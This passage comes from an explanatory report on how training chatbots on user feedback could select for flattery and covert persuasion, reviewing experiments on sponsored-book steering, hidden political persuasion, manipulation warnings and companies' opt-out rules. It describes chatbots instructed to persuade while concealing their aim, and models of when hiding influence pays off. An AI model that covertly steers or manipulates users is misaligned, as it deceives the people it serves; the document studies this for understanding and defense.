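| **Does not know** | A ChatGPT user finds the praise ridiculous and clicks thumbs-down in irritation | A shopper buys the vacuum cleaner that the chatbot described most warmly |

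The chance of noticing, d in the formula g − d × c, depends on the table's columns. The rows matter only if knowing about the training changes what people do. Knowing might make them read more carefully, which would raise d, and object to things they would otherwise let pass, which would raise the penalty, c. But the ChatGPT user's irritated click can change the model as much as the paid rater's low mark, and the rater who believes the statistic rewards the answer containing it despite knowing what the rating is for.

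No published experiment seems to have compared chatbot users who were told that their reactions train the model with users who were not, to see how much influence each group noticed. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study knew that they were judging, but the study had no uninformed group to compare them with.

In the closest experiment, reported in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024), 750 people listened to songs in two sessions on a player the researchers had built. Before the second session, each person read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learns people's tastes. Those who read that it mainly looks at likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those who read that it mainly looks at listening time. Half of the participants also expected personal recommendations at the end, and they behaved differently from the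 other half on almost every measure. In a survey afterward, nearly half said they adjust their behavior on their own apps. Some said they ignore things they like so that the app won't show them too many more.

This suggests that informed users would give different, and perhaps better, feedback. Someone who enjoys a chatbot's flattery but does not want more of it might withhold the thumbs-up after learning what it does. That would help only with influence the person has already noticed. Users would also have less incentive to do this than the listeners in the music experiment, who were shaping their own recommendations, because each user's rating is one of millions that train a shared model. Cen and colleagues did not measure whether participants noticed any influence, and all the participants knew that the researchers would learn from their behavior.

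### Failing to see one's own shift

A notice about training can raise d only if people can recognize influence when they look for it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that suggested ways to continue their sentences. The researchers had set the assistant to argue to some of these participants that social media is good for society, and to the rest that it is bad.

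The assistant affected both what people wrote and what they said they believed. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who wrote with the favorable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant shifted opinion about as far in the other direction. Both shifts were around a fifth of a standard deviation, which is usually considered small.

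Few participants noticed the assistant's slant. Of the complete sentences it suggested, 86% supported its assigned side. Yet only 10% of participants who already held that view disagreed that the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", as did 30% of those who held the opposite view. The wording is slightly ambiguous, because a one-sided suggestion can still be reasonable, but more than half of the participants whose views the assistant contradicted agreed with the description.

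Most participants also did not think the assistant had changed their argument. Only 34% of those who shared its view, and about 20% of those who did not, said it had. These answers are weaker evidence than they seem for Jakesch and colleagues' conclusion that people were often unaware of the assistant's influence. A rise from 35% to 45% requires only ten people in a hundred to change their answer, so many of those who denied being influenced may have been right. The study compared groups, so it cannot show which individuals changed their minds.

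The difference between 10% and 30% matters for training. If people are less likely to notice a slant they share, a model that learns to match its slant to each reader will please more people and attract fewer objections.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, compared how much influence people perceived with how much was measured. In one experiment, 120 participants watched moving dots and estimated what percentage moved to the right. They worked with three algorithms in turn, always giving their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. One algorithm was always correct. Another overstated the percentage by about 25 points on average.

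After working with the biased algorithm, people overestimated by 2.7 points, up from 0.6 at the start. The accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. On a common scale, the two effects were about the same size, but participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. Any such scale depends partly on the researchers' choices, although two different methods gave the same result. Participants may also have taken "influence" to mean advice they had decided to rely on, which would exclude influence they did not notice.

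In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm. They overestimated by 5 points on average, and their bias grew by about one point with each block of trials.

Another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments more closely resembles training on human feedback. Fifty people looked briefly at groups of faces and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their judgments gave that answer 65% of the time. When new participants saw the classifier's answers, their own "more sad" judgments rose from 50% to 56%, and reached 61% in the final block. The bias did not grow in this way when people saw other people's judgments instead.

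The people who supplied the first judgments did not know they were slightly biased, so none of them could have corrected the classifier. If users absorb a chatbot's slant in the same way, they will stop reacting against it, much as Bob stopped objecting to conspiracy theories. Nobody has yet demonstrated this with feedback on a chatbot, and judging faces shown briefly is very different from judging advice.

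### Shoppers and sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured both influence and noticing. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalog of 5,495 titles, and told them they would receive it afterward. Of the books each person saw, the software randomly marked a fifth as sponsored, so someone who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

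One group used a search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5:

- **Plain chat.** The chatbot showed sponsored books first but used the catalog's own descriptions.
- **Blunt persuasion.** Its instructions were to push the sponsored books hard.
- **Labeled persuasion.** It pushed just as hard, but participants read a warning beforehand and saw the word "Sponsored" beside the promoted books.
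- **Subtle persuasion.** It had to promote the sponsored books without arousing suspicion.

Both chatbots were instructed never to mention sponsorship, so the blunt one was no more honest than the subtle one. Only the subtle one was also instructed to avoid detection.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Detection accuracy | Experience, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 3.85 |
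| Plain chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Blunt persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 4.16 |
| Labeled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 4.03 |
| Subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 4.08 |

The chat format itself made little difference, since the gap between search and plain chat could be due to chance. Persuasion more than doubled the share of sponsored choices, and the five models did not differ significantly.

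The third and fourth columns are easy to confuse. After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the books they thought the system had favored. Detection accuracy is the percentage of these picks that were sponsored, averaged over the whole group, with anyone who reported no bias scored as zero. Someone who picked two books, one of them sponsored, scored 50%. The 17.9% for blunt persuasion is low mainly because few people reported bias, and those who did were right about the books 80% of the time.

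Even the reports of bias probably overstate how much people noticed. About 11% of participants reported bias with search or plain chat, and they picked the right books only 24% and 38% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. If a similar share would have reported bias whatever the chatbot did, blunt persuasion raised the share who really noticed it by about 11 percentage points, and subtle persuasion by only three or four, which could be chance. But the people who reported bias in the subtle version picked the right books 68% of the time, so some of them had clearly noticed something.

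The chatbots promoted sponsored books with superlatives and links to the shopper's tastes, and they described the other books flatly or added caveats. Shoppers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot played down the others in this way. This is a correlation, since the models chose which techniques to use in each conversation. It suggests that shoppers noticed so little partly because they may recognize a sales pitch for one book without realizing that the chatbot has undersold four others.

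Participants could also exchange their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between versions. Salvi and colleagues interpret this as a sign of genuine conviction, but it could also mean that people cared little which of several well-reviewed books they got. After the researchers revealed the promotion, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each persuasive version.

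People rated the overall experience of every chat version higher than that of search, and they rated chat with blunt persuasion as highly as plain chat. Training only on these ratings would therefore neither reward nor discourage steering, while training on sponsored sales would reward it heavily.

### When concealment pays

These figures allow a rough test of the claim that feedback favors hidden influence. As an illustration, let g be what the store gains from one sponsored choice, and c what it loses when one shopper notices bias. The average score per shopper is then

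blunt persuasion: 0.612 g − 0.223 c

subtle persuasion: 0.407 g − 0.146 c

Subtlety reduces sponsored choices by 0.205 per shopper and reports of bias by 0.077. It therefore scores higher only if 0.077c is greater than 0.205g, that is, if c is more than about 2.7 times g. Subtracting the 11% who report bias anyway makes no difference, because it lowers the reporting rate equally with and without subtlety.

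If the store loses as much from being noticed as it gains from one sale, the blunt version beats the subtle one, 0.389 to 0.261. The subtle version does better only when the loss from being noticed is large. If that loss is very large, the store may do best not to persuade at all. On these figures, plain chat overtakes subtle persuasion once the loss (c) is more than about 3.5 times the gain from a sale (g), although that threshold depends on a small difference in bias reports that could be due to chance.

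The margins of error around the 2.7 threshold are wide enough that the true value could be anywhere from about 1 to about 10. The two versions also ran a few weeks apart, with separately recruited participants.

The experiment gives only a hint of c's size. Full disclosure led about five more shoppers in a hundred to give up their book, a tiny loss compared with 2.7 sales for each person who notices. But participants were choosing a free book from a shop they would never visit again. If a regular customer who notices bias leaves for good, and would otherwise have bought three more sponsored books, then c is 3g and the subtle version beats the blunt one. A store that trains on a year of purchases may therefore have more reason to hide its persuasion than one that trains on today's sales.

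The researchers instructed the chatbots to persuade, so none of them learned this behavior from sales or complaints. The experiment shows that current models can do both kinds of persuasion and roughly how effective each is, but not that training on feedback would lead a model to adopt either.

### Labels and instructions

Labels did little in the shopping experiment to counter influence that people may rarely notice unaided. The share of sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The expected share without any promotion was 20%, so the labels removed about 14% of the promotion's effect, or 37% at the favorable end of the margin of error.

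Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found a much larger reduction when people could read the chatbot's instructions. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that argued for a set position. One group received no disclosure. A second group saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. The label reflects an EU rule that took effect days later and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend, its method of persuasion and its orders to conceal its goal.

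Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without disclosure and by 13.1 points with the AI label alone. It rose by 6.3 points among participants who had read the instructions. These participants also found the conversation more manipulative and argued against it more in their own minds. The label probably didn't reduce persuasion because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of people in every group said so afterward.

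The labels did tell shoppers something new, so their weak effect needs another explanation. One possible explanation is that they showed which books the store was promoting but not how the chatbot was promoting them. A shopper who discounts the praise for a sponsored book still doesn't know that the chatbot has talked down the others. The British participants had also heard in general terms that someone was trying to persuade them, because the researchers presented the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They still shifted by 12.6 points. In both experiments, then, most of the persuasive effect remained when people knew that someone had a motive, and the large reduction came when people learned how the chatbot would act on that motive.

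The tasks also differed. A person discussing a policy can rely on an existing opinion, which a shopper who has never heard of any of the five books does not have. Choosing a promoted novel may also seem harmless, even to someone who has read the label. Nobody has compared labels with full instructions in the same task, so how much each difference contributed is unknown.

Disclosure also has a drawback. The British chatbot was told to persuade with facts and evidence, so participants who discounted what it said may have rejected some sound arguments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that the effect may fade as people get used to such notices, and that a company could misrepresent its purposes.

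### Exposing tactics during the conversation

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, went further by pointing out manipulation as it happened. They had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to steer them toward a harmful goal, such as taking high financial risks. After the third reply, the interface began tagging messages that used a manipulative tactic for about half of the participants. These participants could open a tagged message to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of how the tactic might affect them and what hidden goal it might serve.

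Participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale without these warnings, and 3.3 points with them. Some of this difference may reflect how people answered rather than what they believed, because someone who has just seen a reply flagged as manipulative may be reluctant to admit that it worked. But warned participants also trusted the chatbot's intentions much less.

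The warned participants' messages are less encouraging. Smith and colleagues classified 1,927 messages and found no resistance in 40.5%. Participants challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%. More often they disputed the advice itself or asked for something more specific. A developer who trained on these conversations would see many ordinary follow-up questions from people who had been explicitly warned.

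The interface also had an advantage that a real product would lack, because the chatbot planned each tactic before writing and the interface read the plan. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. If specialists looking for manipulation often disagree about where it is, a user asking about savings accounts is unlikely to spot it more reliably, with or without a notice about training.

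### What a notice about training could say

A notice such as "your reactions help train this model" would be news to many users, unlike the AI label in the British experiment. But both describe the system and not its effect on the reader. The notice would probably change how people use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons more than what they notice in the answers, though this is a guess from related experiments.

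A more specific notice would be harder to write. In the British experiment, the researchers could display the chatbot's instructions because they had written them. When a model picks up a habit from its users' reactions, no instructions describe that habit. The full instructions for Meta's heart-trained model, for example, would not have mentioned its farewells. A company can warn users about a learned habit only after finding it, such as by comparing the new version with an older one. It could then say that the model was trained to earn approval and, in tests, sided with users who were wrong more often than the previous version did. It is unknown whether such a notice would help people recognize the next case of flattery.

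The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could repeat the shopping study with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply and tell a random half of the shoppers that their reactions train the assistant. If the informed half gave blunt persuasion more thumbs-down than the other half did, but reported bias no more often, then telling them would have raised c and left d unchanged. Participants would still know they were in a study, which may make them more alert than people using a chatbot at home.

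## A field experiment on how much covert persuasion achieves

Participants in a study may be on their guard, but the study usually ensures that they talk to the chatbot about the relevant subject. The shoppers, for example, had come to choose a book. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion without ensuring this. They gave people a general-purpose assistant for about three months and waited for the subject to come up.

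### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

The researchers built a platform much like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. For four weeks, participants got used to the platform by doing small paid tasks, such as planning trips and checking political claims. People who already used another chatbot could bring over their preferences. Average trust in the platform rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

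The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups for eight weeks:

- **Covert persuasion (1,422 people).** The assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone without conditions.
- **No persuasion (1,106 people).** The assistant had no such instructions.
- **Open persuasion (632 people).** Participants used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks. In the final survey, they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

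The covert instructions let the assistant add only one or two sentences about basic income, at most once per conversation, when the user's conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. A second model looked for closing paragraphs that brought up the policy awkwardly, and the platform deleted these before the user saw them. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to many everyday subjects. Both should have made covert persuasion easier.

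| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Rise in "trying to persuade" ratings, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Rise in "biased" ratings, in standard deviations | 0.12 | 1.28 |

The covert shift in attitude was about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, with a margin of error that reaches zero. On the yes-or-no question about $1,500 a month, the true effect could be anywhere from 1.6 percentage points in the wrong direction to 3.7 in the intended direction. Weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the effect grew over the eight weeks.

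### Few openings, and little said in them

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. The covert assistant had trouble getting people to do either.

After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had come across the subject. Some mentions were too balanced to count as persuasion, and a classifier found that only 44% of the group had a conversation in which the assistant argued for its assigned side.

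If the instructions affected only people who received the argument, the effect on them was

0.034 / 0.51 = 0.067 standard deviations

where 0.51 is the increase in the share of people who received it, among those who took the final survey. This is twice the average effect but less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Lack of opportunity therefore explains a factor of about two in the tenfold difference, and the weakness of the message explains a factor of about five.

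The message was weak partly because it was short. The sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 per open conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems beat champion debaters and professional canvassers mainly by supplying more information faster. A covert assistant loses most of this advantage because it can't fill a conversation about someone's rent with facts about a national policy.

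Velez and colleagues predicted from people's earlier chats how often the subject could come up. The third of people with the most predicted opportunities had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the first group's opinions moved no further than the second's.

An earlier pilot on the same platform suggests that covert persuasion can work better when the conversation is about the topic the assistant is trying to persuade people on. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which secretly either argued that social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 by the final survey, which was too small to distinguish from chance. The pilot differed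 from the main experiment in topic and comparison group, so its figures give only a rough idea of how much a full conversation on the topic adds.

These results count against the assumption that influence is strong merely because people do not notice it. If nobody resists a message, it only keeps the persuasive force it already had, which is small for two sentences mentioned in passing.

The tenfold difference is an average, and covert persuasion did relatively better when the assistant argued for basic income than when it argued against it. Among opponents of the policy, covert persuasion had about a quarter of the effect of the open conversation (0.057 compared with 0.22 standard deviations). Among supporters, it had about a twentieth (0.022 compared with 0.42). The assistant brought up basic income more easily when arguing for it, and its arguments against often began by conceding the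 benefits. The researchers had not planned to compare the two groups, but the difference suggests that the effect of covert persuasion depends heavily on how naturally an argument fits into other conversations.

### How often politics comes up

Many political subjects come up even less often, which leaves fewer chances to persuade people about them. On the researchers' platform, 1.8% of conversations concerned economic problems, but only 0.3% concerned immigration and 0.04% abortion. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in one week concerned elections or voting, and that people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01%.

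Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and that changing a view they already hold is harder. The company behind a popular chatbot already has its users' attention, though usually on some other subject. If the chatbot changes the subject, people may notice. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 Elon Musk's chatbot Grok started inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into chats about baseball and sinus treatments.

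Opportunities to persuade increase when people have to decide something. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting, ten times the September share. People were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and ballot measures than in prominent contests. Velez and colleagues expect people who discuss politics with a chatbot to be the most politically engaged and the hardest to persuade. That may be true of a Senate race, but someone who asks about an unfamiliar judge may not have an opinion yet, and so may be easier to persuade.

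### Whether users noticed

Users noticed the persuasion a little. On a five-point scale, the covert group rated the platform 0.13 points higher than the control group did for trying to persuade them, and 0.12 points higher for bias. The 0.13-point difference could mean that 13 people in 100 raised their answer by one point, or that fewer people raised theirs by more.

Hiding the persuasion cut both its effect and the suspicion it aroused to about a tenth of their levels in the open conversation. This comparison is rough because one group rated weeks of use and the other rated a conversation it had just finished.

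The covert group was also slightly less willing to recommend the platform (by 0.13 points) and to keep using it (by 0.14 points). It trusted the platform about as much as other participants did and sent about as many messages. But the researchers paid participants for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, so anyone put off by the assistant had a reason to keep talking to it. Willingness to continue is probably a better guide than message counts to what unpaid users would do, although the difference is only just statistically significant by the usual standard.

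For a company that trains on continued use, this matters more than the small change in opinion. Changing someone's mind about basic income doesn't obviously make them more likely to return, so g in the formula g − d × c is about zero, while anyone who is put off adds to the penalty, d × c. Training on return visits would therefore tend to remove this kind of persuasion, even though few people noticed it.

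Velez and colleagues also tested how a reward model would score covert and open replies. They took 437 messages that had led the covert assistant to mention basic income, and had a model answer each one again under the open instructions. A public reward model scored the covert reply higher in 67% of pairs. This rose to 80% when the open reply also mentioned basic income. When the open reply did not mention it, the average scores did not differ significantly.

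Training on these scores would therefore favor subtle over open persuasion, as the selection argument implies. But the open replies may have lost points for going off topic rather than for trying to persuade. The test also left out replies from an assistant with no persuasive instructions. If those scored higher than the subtle ones, training would favor not mentioning basic income.

Persuasion does not always lower a chatbot's ratings, however. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. People rated the chatbot as more informative and more collaborative when it promoted the theory than when it debunked it. A company that trained on those ratings would reward the misleading version. Both versions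 argued for a position, so the result does not show that people prefer persuasion to ordinary conversation.

### One point of opinion, a billion users

A shift of one percentage point is a net change of one person's answer in a hundred, but across a very large product it could change many answers. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) provides a user count for a rough calculation. Suppose that all of a billion users would respond as the participants did, and that each has 80 conversations over eight weeks, the minimum for full payment in the study. Suppose also that requests for voting advice are as common as on Claude and spread evenly across users, so that about 0.8% of users make one.

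| Strategy | People it applies to | Effect | Net answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion of all users | 1 billion | 1 point | 10 million |
| An open conversation with every user | 1 billion | 21 points | 210 million |
| An open conversation only with users who ask how to vote | 8 million | 21 points | 1.7 million |

The covert figure already includes people who never came across the subject. To match it, a company would need to hold open conversations with about 48 million users, or one in 21. If fewer users than that would complete such a conversation, covert persuasion changes more minds, even though its effect per person is weaker.

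Multiplying by a billion also multiplies the margin of error, which for covert persuasion runs from 16 million answers changed in the wrong direction to 37 million in the intended one. In the experiment, each person faced arguments against their existing view, whereas a company trying to win a vote would push everyone the same way and gain little from people who already agree.

Even a shift this small could matter in a close race. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* makes this point about political advertising, whose effect on vote choice it puts at less than one percentage point. Shifts of this size would also be hard to detect from outside. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong persuasion seen in studies has not appeared in the real world. That absence is good evidence against frequent shifts of 21 points, but a one-point shift could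 easily be lost in the ordinary movement of opinion polls.

An auditor with access to the chatbot would have a better chance of detecting covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues point out that it has to appear in the text, so outsiders could send the same questions repeatedly and look for a change in the answers.

### Influence that needs no opening

The researchers chose an opinion to change and told the assistant to change it. A model trained on engagement has no such target and will learn whatever increases engagement in the conversations people already have. This is more likely to affect people's mood, their reliance on the chatbot, or how they see themselves than their views on basic income. A chatbot can flatter someone while fixing a spreadsheet formula, or encourage them to come back with the next one. The covert assistant worked basic income into 3.4% of conversations, but a warm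 or flattering tone can appear in nearly all of them.

Frequent exposure does not prove a large effect, and in this experiment people who had a greater number of persuasive conversations were no more persuaded. But advice about someone's own life can influence them more than a passing remark about policy. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) randomly assigned some of about 4,000 Americans to talk with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their finances. Most asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally advised them to cut back. The advice changed how their expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but their understanding of economic concepts hardly changed. The advice was open and may have been sound, and the researchers had arranged the conversation. Still, the assistant did not have to look for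 a chance to give advice, because people had asked what to do.

The experiment also did not test selection over many rounds. The covert instructions stayed the same for eight weeks, and nothing the assistant learned from one user changed how it treated the next. Before the experiment, the researchers had used an automated method to improve the instructions. It scored them on how often and how naturally the assistant brought up basic income, and on whether the assistant did so equally often in both directions, but not on whether anyone changed their mind.

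When the researchers saw that too few people were encountering the subject, they altered the news digest and home page, and the share who had encountered it nearly doubled in three weeks. This is a small example of what repeated adjustment can do. A company that kept adjusting its product to raise some measure of success could find such changes by trial and error, without anyone planning to persuade users.

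Such a company could also detect much smaller effects than the researchers could. With 2,566 people in the final survey, the experiment could not distinguish a one-point effect from zero. An A/B test with a million users in each group would almost certainly detect a one-point change in the share who came back the next day.

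## What opting out of training changes

Anyone who would rather not help a company detect such effects can opt out in the chatbot's settings at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or, in some countries, through Meta's objection form. These controls limit the company's training on a person's conversations, but they have much less effect on how the trained model treats that person.

### Four companies' rules in late 2026

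OpenAI trains on consumer chats by default. Users can opt out by turning off "Improve the model for everyone", according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. The coding tool Codex and ChatGPT's voice mode have separate settings. In Daybreak, a program for sensitive security work, OpenAI may train on sessions even when the main setting is off. Opting out applies only to new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

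Google's switch, Keep Activity, is on by default for adults. Google warns that turning it off disconnects Gemini from Gmail, Google Maps, YouTube and several other services, so people who turn it off can no longer use Gemini to search their email.

Meta offers the least choice. It lists people's interactions with its AI among the sources it continually adds to its training data, and PolitiFact reported in November 2025 that people who use the chatbot could not opt out. Europeans have more rights, and Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) promised EU users a form for objecting. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, found the option when connecting through London but not from the United States. With an American account, the London link led only to an error message. Meta adds controls piecemeal. Bell (2026), in *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual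 data'*, reported that in September 2026 the company let owners of its smart glasses opt out of training on what the glasses see.

Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* supply most of the remaining details in the table.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on consumer chats | Yes, by default | If the user allows it in a required choice | Yes, by default for adults | Yes |
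| Where to refuse | Data controls | Privacy Settings | Gemini's Activity page | Objection form in the UK and EU |
| How long it keeps chats | No fixed limit for saved chats, 30 days for temporary ones | Five years with training allowed, otherwise 30 days | 18 months by default, or 72 hours with Keep Activity off | No fixed limit |
| May train on a rated chat after a refusal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
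| Whether the switch covers usage metrics | Unclear | Unclear | Only partly | Unclear |
| Business accounts | No training by default | No training by default | No training by default | Separate commercial terms |

The fourth row matters most for the selection argument. At OpenAI and Anthropic, giving a response a thumbs up or down lets the company train on the entire conversation, whatever the user chose in the settings. When someone with Keep Activity off submits feedback to Google, the company also collects their chats from the last 24 hours, including uploaded files, and may keep this material for three years. Someone who rates a pasta recipe in the evening may therefore also hand over a conversation about a rash from that morning.

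Opting out removes most implicit feedback but not product ratings. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* compared six developers' policies in May 2025 and found that only Anthropic and Google clearly stated that they trained on user feedback. OpenAI now also says so explicitly on its help pages.

The effect of opting out on usage metrics is less clear. Google includes "product usage" in the saved activity it may train on. Until someone deletes their account, it also keeps a record of how often they use Gemini. Google promises not to train AI models on future chats while Keep Activity is off, unless the user sends feedback. But it also says that Gemini's settings do not control its use of chats to create anonymized data for improving its services, and it does not explain how the two statements fit together.

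OpenAI and Anthropic mention conversations and coding sessions when they describe their opt-out settings, but not return visits or time spent. That omission does not prove that either company trains on such data after a person opts out. But a person who has opted out may still be counted in an A/B test, where whether they return the next day helps decide which version everyone gets.

OpenAI and Anthropic exclude business customers' chats from training by default, and BGR's *How To Stop Google Gemini From Training On Your Personal Chats* describes the same rule for company-managed Google accounts. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* calls this better protection for businesses a two-tiered system. But in the version of *Is my data used for model training?* for commercial products, Anthropic says it may train on business chats after someone submits feedback, for example with the thumbs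 buttons.

Meta's recent dispute with businesses was about their websites, not their chats. New commercial terms in October 2026 would have let Meta train on content from sites connected to business accounts. After protests, Meta removed the word "train" and limited the permitted uses to advertising and business products, though Cole notes that the terms still leave it considerable freedom.

### Anthropic's change of terms

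Under an older version of its *Privacy Policy*, Anthropic trained on a person's chats only if they opted in, reported the material themselves, or wrote something that its safety systems flagged. On August 28, 2025, Anthropic announced a different arrangement for its Free, Pro and Max plans in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*.

Existing users saw a window asking them to accept the new terms and decide about training. Anthropic moved the deadline from September 28 to October 8, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. After that date, people had to choose before they could keep using Claude. New users chose when they signed up.

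The new terms applied to new chats and to old ones that the user resumed. If the user had allowed training, Anthropic would keep these chats for five years instead of 30 days. It would also keep feedback for five years. Users could keep a conversation out of future training by deleting it.

Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the company could now train on chats unless the user disabled the setting. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* classifies it the same way. The "choice" and "opt-out" descriptions are both partly right. The setting stays on until someone turns it off, so a hurried click counts as agreement. But the deadline forces people to look at the question at least once, whereas a ChatGPT user may never open the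 settings page that contains OpenAI's switch.

None of the four companies seems to publish an opt-out rate. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* argues that most people leave default settings alone, particularly when a setting has no visible effect, but it gives no figure for chatbots. It also criticizes the name of OpenAI's switch, because turning off "Improve the model for everyone" sounds selfish. Many users do not know that their chats train models, which probably keeps the opt-out rate low.

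### What a person agrees to

Terms of service cover what data a company may collect, how long it may keep the data, and whether employees may read it. In Europe, this processing may not rely on consent in the legal sense. Google cites its "legitimate interests" as its legal basis for using chats to improve models, and asks for consent only for certain features, such as training on audio recordings.

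The companies do tell users that training affects other people. Anthropic promised in its announcement that training would produce better models for everyone, with improved coding and reasoning. But the announcement describes only improvements. It doesn't explain that a reworded question may count as a complaint, or that a user's thanks may teach the model to repeat a mistake the user overlooked.

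Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister, it assures her that she did nothing wrong, and she thanks it. She may have knowingly allowed the company to store the conversation and train on it, but nobody asked her whether her thanks should make the model side with the next person who describes a quarrel, and that person did not agree to it either.

Permission to process data can also pass to a company the user never dealt with. For example, the older version of Anthropic's policy allowed Anthropic to disclose personal data in a merger or bankruptcy.

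Suppose the maker of a companion app goes bankrupt and sells its users' chats with the rest of the business. Someone who confided in a companion two years earlier could not have known who would later own the conversation.

A log of companion chats records which replies kept people talking. If the company is sold, the new owner could train on those reactions for a purpose the users never considered, provided the terms and the law allow it. Users who delete old chats before the sale may keep them from the new owner, but those chats will still influence any model already trained on them.

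### Why opting out does not protect the person

In a product with a million equally active users, one person's reactions make up a millionth of the feedback. If that person opts out, the reward model will learn almost exactly what it would have learned anyway. They will still use the same chatbot as everyone else, with any tendency to flatter that other people's feedback has reinforced.

Opting out of training does not stop the model from adapting to a user. OpenAI has separate settings for training and for memory, which lets ChatGPT use what it knows about a person. Someone can therefore refuse to contribute training data and still give the model months of personal details to draw on. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the trained chatbot encouraged a harmful wish in some users and not others, based on a short profile or the conversation itself. It could do this with a user it had never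 trained on, as long as it had trained on others who gave similar cues.

A person who turns off memory and uses a temporary chat gives the model less personal information. But their messages still reveal something about them, and the model does not need personal information to invent a fact that would convince nearly everyone.

Privacy is still a good reason to opt out. Opting out can keep a medical question out of a training set and, at Anthropic, shorten the time the company holds it. It also offers limited protection against influence, mostly for other people. It ensures that a person's unnoticed reactions do not help train a model that misleads others, provided the person also stops using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

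### Who remains in the data

When many people opt out, they can change the mix of users who train the model. Suppose a chatbot has a million users and can steer 2% of them without their noticing. The other 980,000 usually notice and object. Now assume that 30% of those others opt out, but only 5% of the steerable users do, perhaps because people who are careful about privacy are also more careful about what a chatbot tells them. The numbers left are

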